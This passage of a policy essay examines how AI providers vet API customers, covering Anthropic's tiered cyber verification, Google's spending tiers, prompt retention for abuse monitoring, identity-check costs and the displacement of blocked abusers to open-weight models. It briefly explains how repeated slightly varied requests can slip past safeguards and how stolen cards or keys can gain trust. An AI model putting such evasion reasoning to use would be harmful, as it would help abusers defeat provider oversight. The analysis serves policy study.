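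According to its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic asks for more evidence as the work becomes riskier. Individuals can apply for the lowest tier, which covers defensive work, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. The middle tier, which covers authorised attacks on a company's own systems, is open only to organisations, normally with at most 75 approved users each. A security firm must show evidence such as an industry accreditation, and reviews take two weeks or longer. Anthropic and the US government together review applicants for the top tier, which covers attacks on systems such as power grids.

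Price plays only a small part in this. Subscribers on the $20 Pro plan can apply for the lowest tier, but Free users can't. Anthropic also promised $35 million in credits to organisations that work on open-source security (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). If each dollar of credit costs 15 cents to serve, those credits would cost Anthropic about $5 million. OpenAI also offers credits to selected maintainers of open-source projects (*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, 2026).

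Both companies also try to stop thieves from taking over approved accounts. OpenAI has required individual Daybreak members to use hardware security keys since September 2026. Anthropic makes approved organisations replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 its lowest tier will stop accepting long-lived keys.

Vetting limits what the wider ecosystem can offer. Anthropic's approval normally covers only work on the customer's own systems, and a developer needs separate permission to serve her customers. She can't yet get permission for a product that lets customers write their own prompts to the model. Although Anthropic can check the developer, it can't easily check her customers. In Armstrong's terms, the provider gives up some of the benefit developers could bring to end users in return for knowing who uses the model.

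### Trust that grows with spending

Google has made its higher tiers easier to reach. According to an older version of its documentation, Tier 2 required more than $250 of past spending in July 2025. It now requires $100. One developer had complained that an application in which AI is only one feature might never reach $250 (*Is tier 1 for kindergarten?*). The letter-answering firm, which spends $80 a month, would have reached Tier 2 in its fourth month under the old rule and now reaches it in its second. The firm takes more than a year to reach Tier 3.

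Google can trust customers sooner because its spending caps limit what it loses if it is wrong. A Tier 2 customer may have paid only $100, but can spend no more than $2,000 a month. Paying in advance reduces the risk further, unless the customer pays with stolen money.

Past spending is weak evidence of honesty. A company that wants to distil a model can easily spend $1,000 and wait a month. A fraudster with a stolen card can charge $100 to it and reach Tier 2 in three days, perhaps before the owner sees a statement. Google also counts spending on its other cloud services, so a company that has never used Gemini may start on a high tier. That helps an honest company, but it also helps an intruder who breaks into the company's account and switches Gemini on.

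A minimum account age is harder to get around quickly than a spending requirement. It also doesn't shut out people without money, such as some students, who only have to wait. But a fraudster can open a thousand accounts and leave them idle for a month, so account age is a better test when the provider also looks at how the customer used the account.

### Do providers watch free users more closely?

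Free users generally have less privacy, but that doesn't always help the provider catch abusers among them. Under Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, human reviewers may read unpaid prompts and answers to help improve its products, but Google first disconnects the text from the user's account, API key and project. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, recorded the same clause in July 2026. A reviewer who comes across a request for malware therefore can't tell who sent it. Such reviews are of little use for screening, though Google may check free users for abuse in other ways.

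Google's cloud service for businesses can review some paying customers' prompts. Authorised employees may assess prompts that its software has flagged, contact the customer and eventually cut off access. The logging used for this review excludes customers who pay by invoice, and others can ask to opt out, according to Google Cloud.

Whether Anthropic stores a user's prompts and answers depends more on the type of contract than on whether the user pays. It stores them for its Free, Pro and Max plans, so a subscriber who pays $200 a month has no more privacy in this respect than someone who pays nothing. The exceptions are organisations to which Anthropic has promised zero data retention, whose prompts and answers it doesn't keep.

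On 9 June 2026, Anthropic stopped applying that promise to its most capable models. It now keeps the prompts sent to those models and the answers they give for 30 days by default, on every platform, according to *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Staff can read them only through a controlled process, for example after an automated system has flagged them, and a log records each access.

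Anthropic's reason is that some attacks are visible only across many requests. An attacker might send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request. If each version has a one-in-200 chance of getting past the safeguards, 500 versions give the attacker a 92% chance of at least one success. A provider that keeps requests after checking them can notice that one customer has sent almost the same request 500 times, while a provider that deletes them has to judge each attempt separately.

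Banks and other regulated businesses found it hard to use models that stored their data. In September 2026, Anthropic offered them a compromise in which the customer keeps the data in its own cloud account and Anthropic's software searches it for signs of misuse. Any warnings go to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee has to read the data. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models without data retention (Anthropic's *Covered Models*). According to The Stack, OpenAI introduced a similar policy a month before Anthropic.

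The compromise works well if someone has stolen a bank's key, because the bank wants to know, but badly if the customer's own managers are behind the misuse, because the warning goes to their company. Anthropic still checks all requests as they arrive. It also knows much more about a large bank than about an anonymous free user, which is a reason to monitor the bank less. But a thief using the bank's key would receive the same trust, so knowing who the customer is can't fully replace monitoring.

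### What honest users give up

Identity checks expose people to leaks of documents they can't easily replace. Gadget Review reports that Anthropic's contractor, Persona, creates a template of the user's face, and users can't change their faces after a leak. Anthropic says that Persona holds the documents and selfies, and that Anthropic doesn't copy them into its own systems or train models on them.

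Neither company accepts a student card or a digital driving licence, so a student who has no passport or other accepted document cannot get access even if she could afford the tokens. OpenAI also requires the document to come from a country on its list.

Some developers have left rather than comply. In *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one developer gave up on his project ideas there, and another cancelled after putting $10 into his account. Others wanted to comply but couldn't. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, CHENCHAOHSUN reported that the system had read a document in the wrong language, and OpenAI's staff replied that they couldn't allow a second attempt. The developer could still use the models already available. People with complaints are more likely to post on a forum, so these cases don't show how many developers the checks turn away.

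People without a card can still use Google's free tier, but they give Google their data in exchange. Google tells users not to submit personal or confidential information to its unpaid services, so the founders of the letter-answering firm would have to test their tool on made-up letters. Teachers also need the free tier to be reliable. In *Gemini API Free Tier's Role*, one user asked for a small guaranteed allowance so that a class demonstration wouldn't fail halfway through.

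A provider could avoid some of these costs by letting a trusted institution vouch for people, as Anthropic does with research groups. A university already knows who its students are, and it could confirm this without sending anyone's passport to an AI company. But the university might be careless about vouching for people if their abuse had no consequences for it.

### Where blocked abusers go

Strict checks prevent less misuse if the people they stop can use another model. An attacker can download an open-weight model, go to a provider with weaker checks or buy access from a reseller. Britain's cybersecurity agency has linked cheap attacks to open-weight models and illegal resellers.

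How much this matters depends on how good the alternatives are. Suppose 100 attackers each do one unit of harm with a provider's model. After the provider introduces strict checks, 20 give up, 20 buy the same model from a reseller and do as much harm as before, and 60 switch to an open-weight model and do 40% as much. The harm falls from 100 units to 44. If a better open-weight model later raises that 40% to 90%, the total rises to 74. The checks then prevent 26 units of harm instead of 56, while inconveniencing honest developers as much as before.

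Some evidence suggests that the strongest models still offer abusers something they can't get elsewhere. The companies that Anthropic accused of distillation went to great trouble to collect Claude's answers, although they could have downloaded other companies' open-weight models. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber found more than 400 flaws that could give an intruder greater control of a computer running a widely used operating system. An attacker with the same model might have found some of them too. OpenAI also delayed its Astra model in August 2026 after the model showed critical hacking abilities in safety tests.

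However, the attackers the British agency described mostly exploited familiar weaknesses, which didn't require the strongest model, so checks on the newest models would hardly affect them. OpenAI also expects dangerous capabilities to spread, and it presents vetted access as a way to give defenders a head start.

This favours strict checks on the few models that have no downloadable equivalent and lighter checks on the rest. Both companies roughly do this. OpenAI requires verification only for certain models and features, and Anthropic's retention rule covers only its Fable and Mythos models. To keep to this pattern, they would also have to relax the checks on older models as open-weight models catch up. In November 2026, Anthropic's list still included Fable 5, released in June, alongside two newer versions.

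### Rules on identifying customers

A provider that checks customers strictly risks losing honest ones to less strict competitors. A law that applied to every provider would remove this disadvantage. Anthropic gives legal obligations as one reason for its identity checks, but does not say which laws.

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal dealt with companies that rent out computing power, and it isn't clear that it would have covered a service that only answers requests to a model. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but does not require them to check customers' identity documents. These 2024 texts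 are not a reliable guide to what companies have to do now.

Rules requiring cloud companies to identify their customers could reach some abusers whom API providers can't. Someone who switches from an API to a large open-weight model needs powerful chips, which many people would have to rent. The cloud company would then know who had rented the chips, even though no AI provider was checking the requests. An attacker who owned enough chips, or who needed only a model small enough to run on an ordinary computer, would escape both checks.
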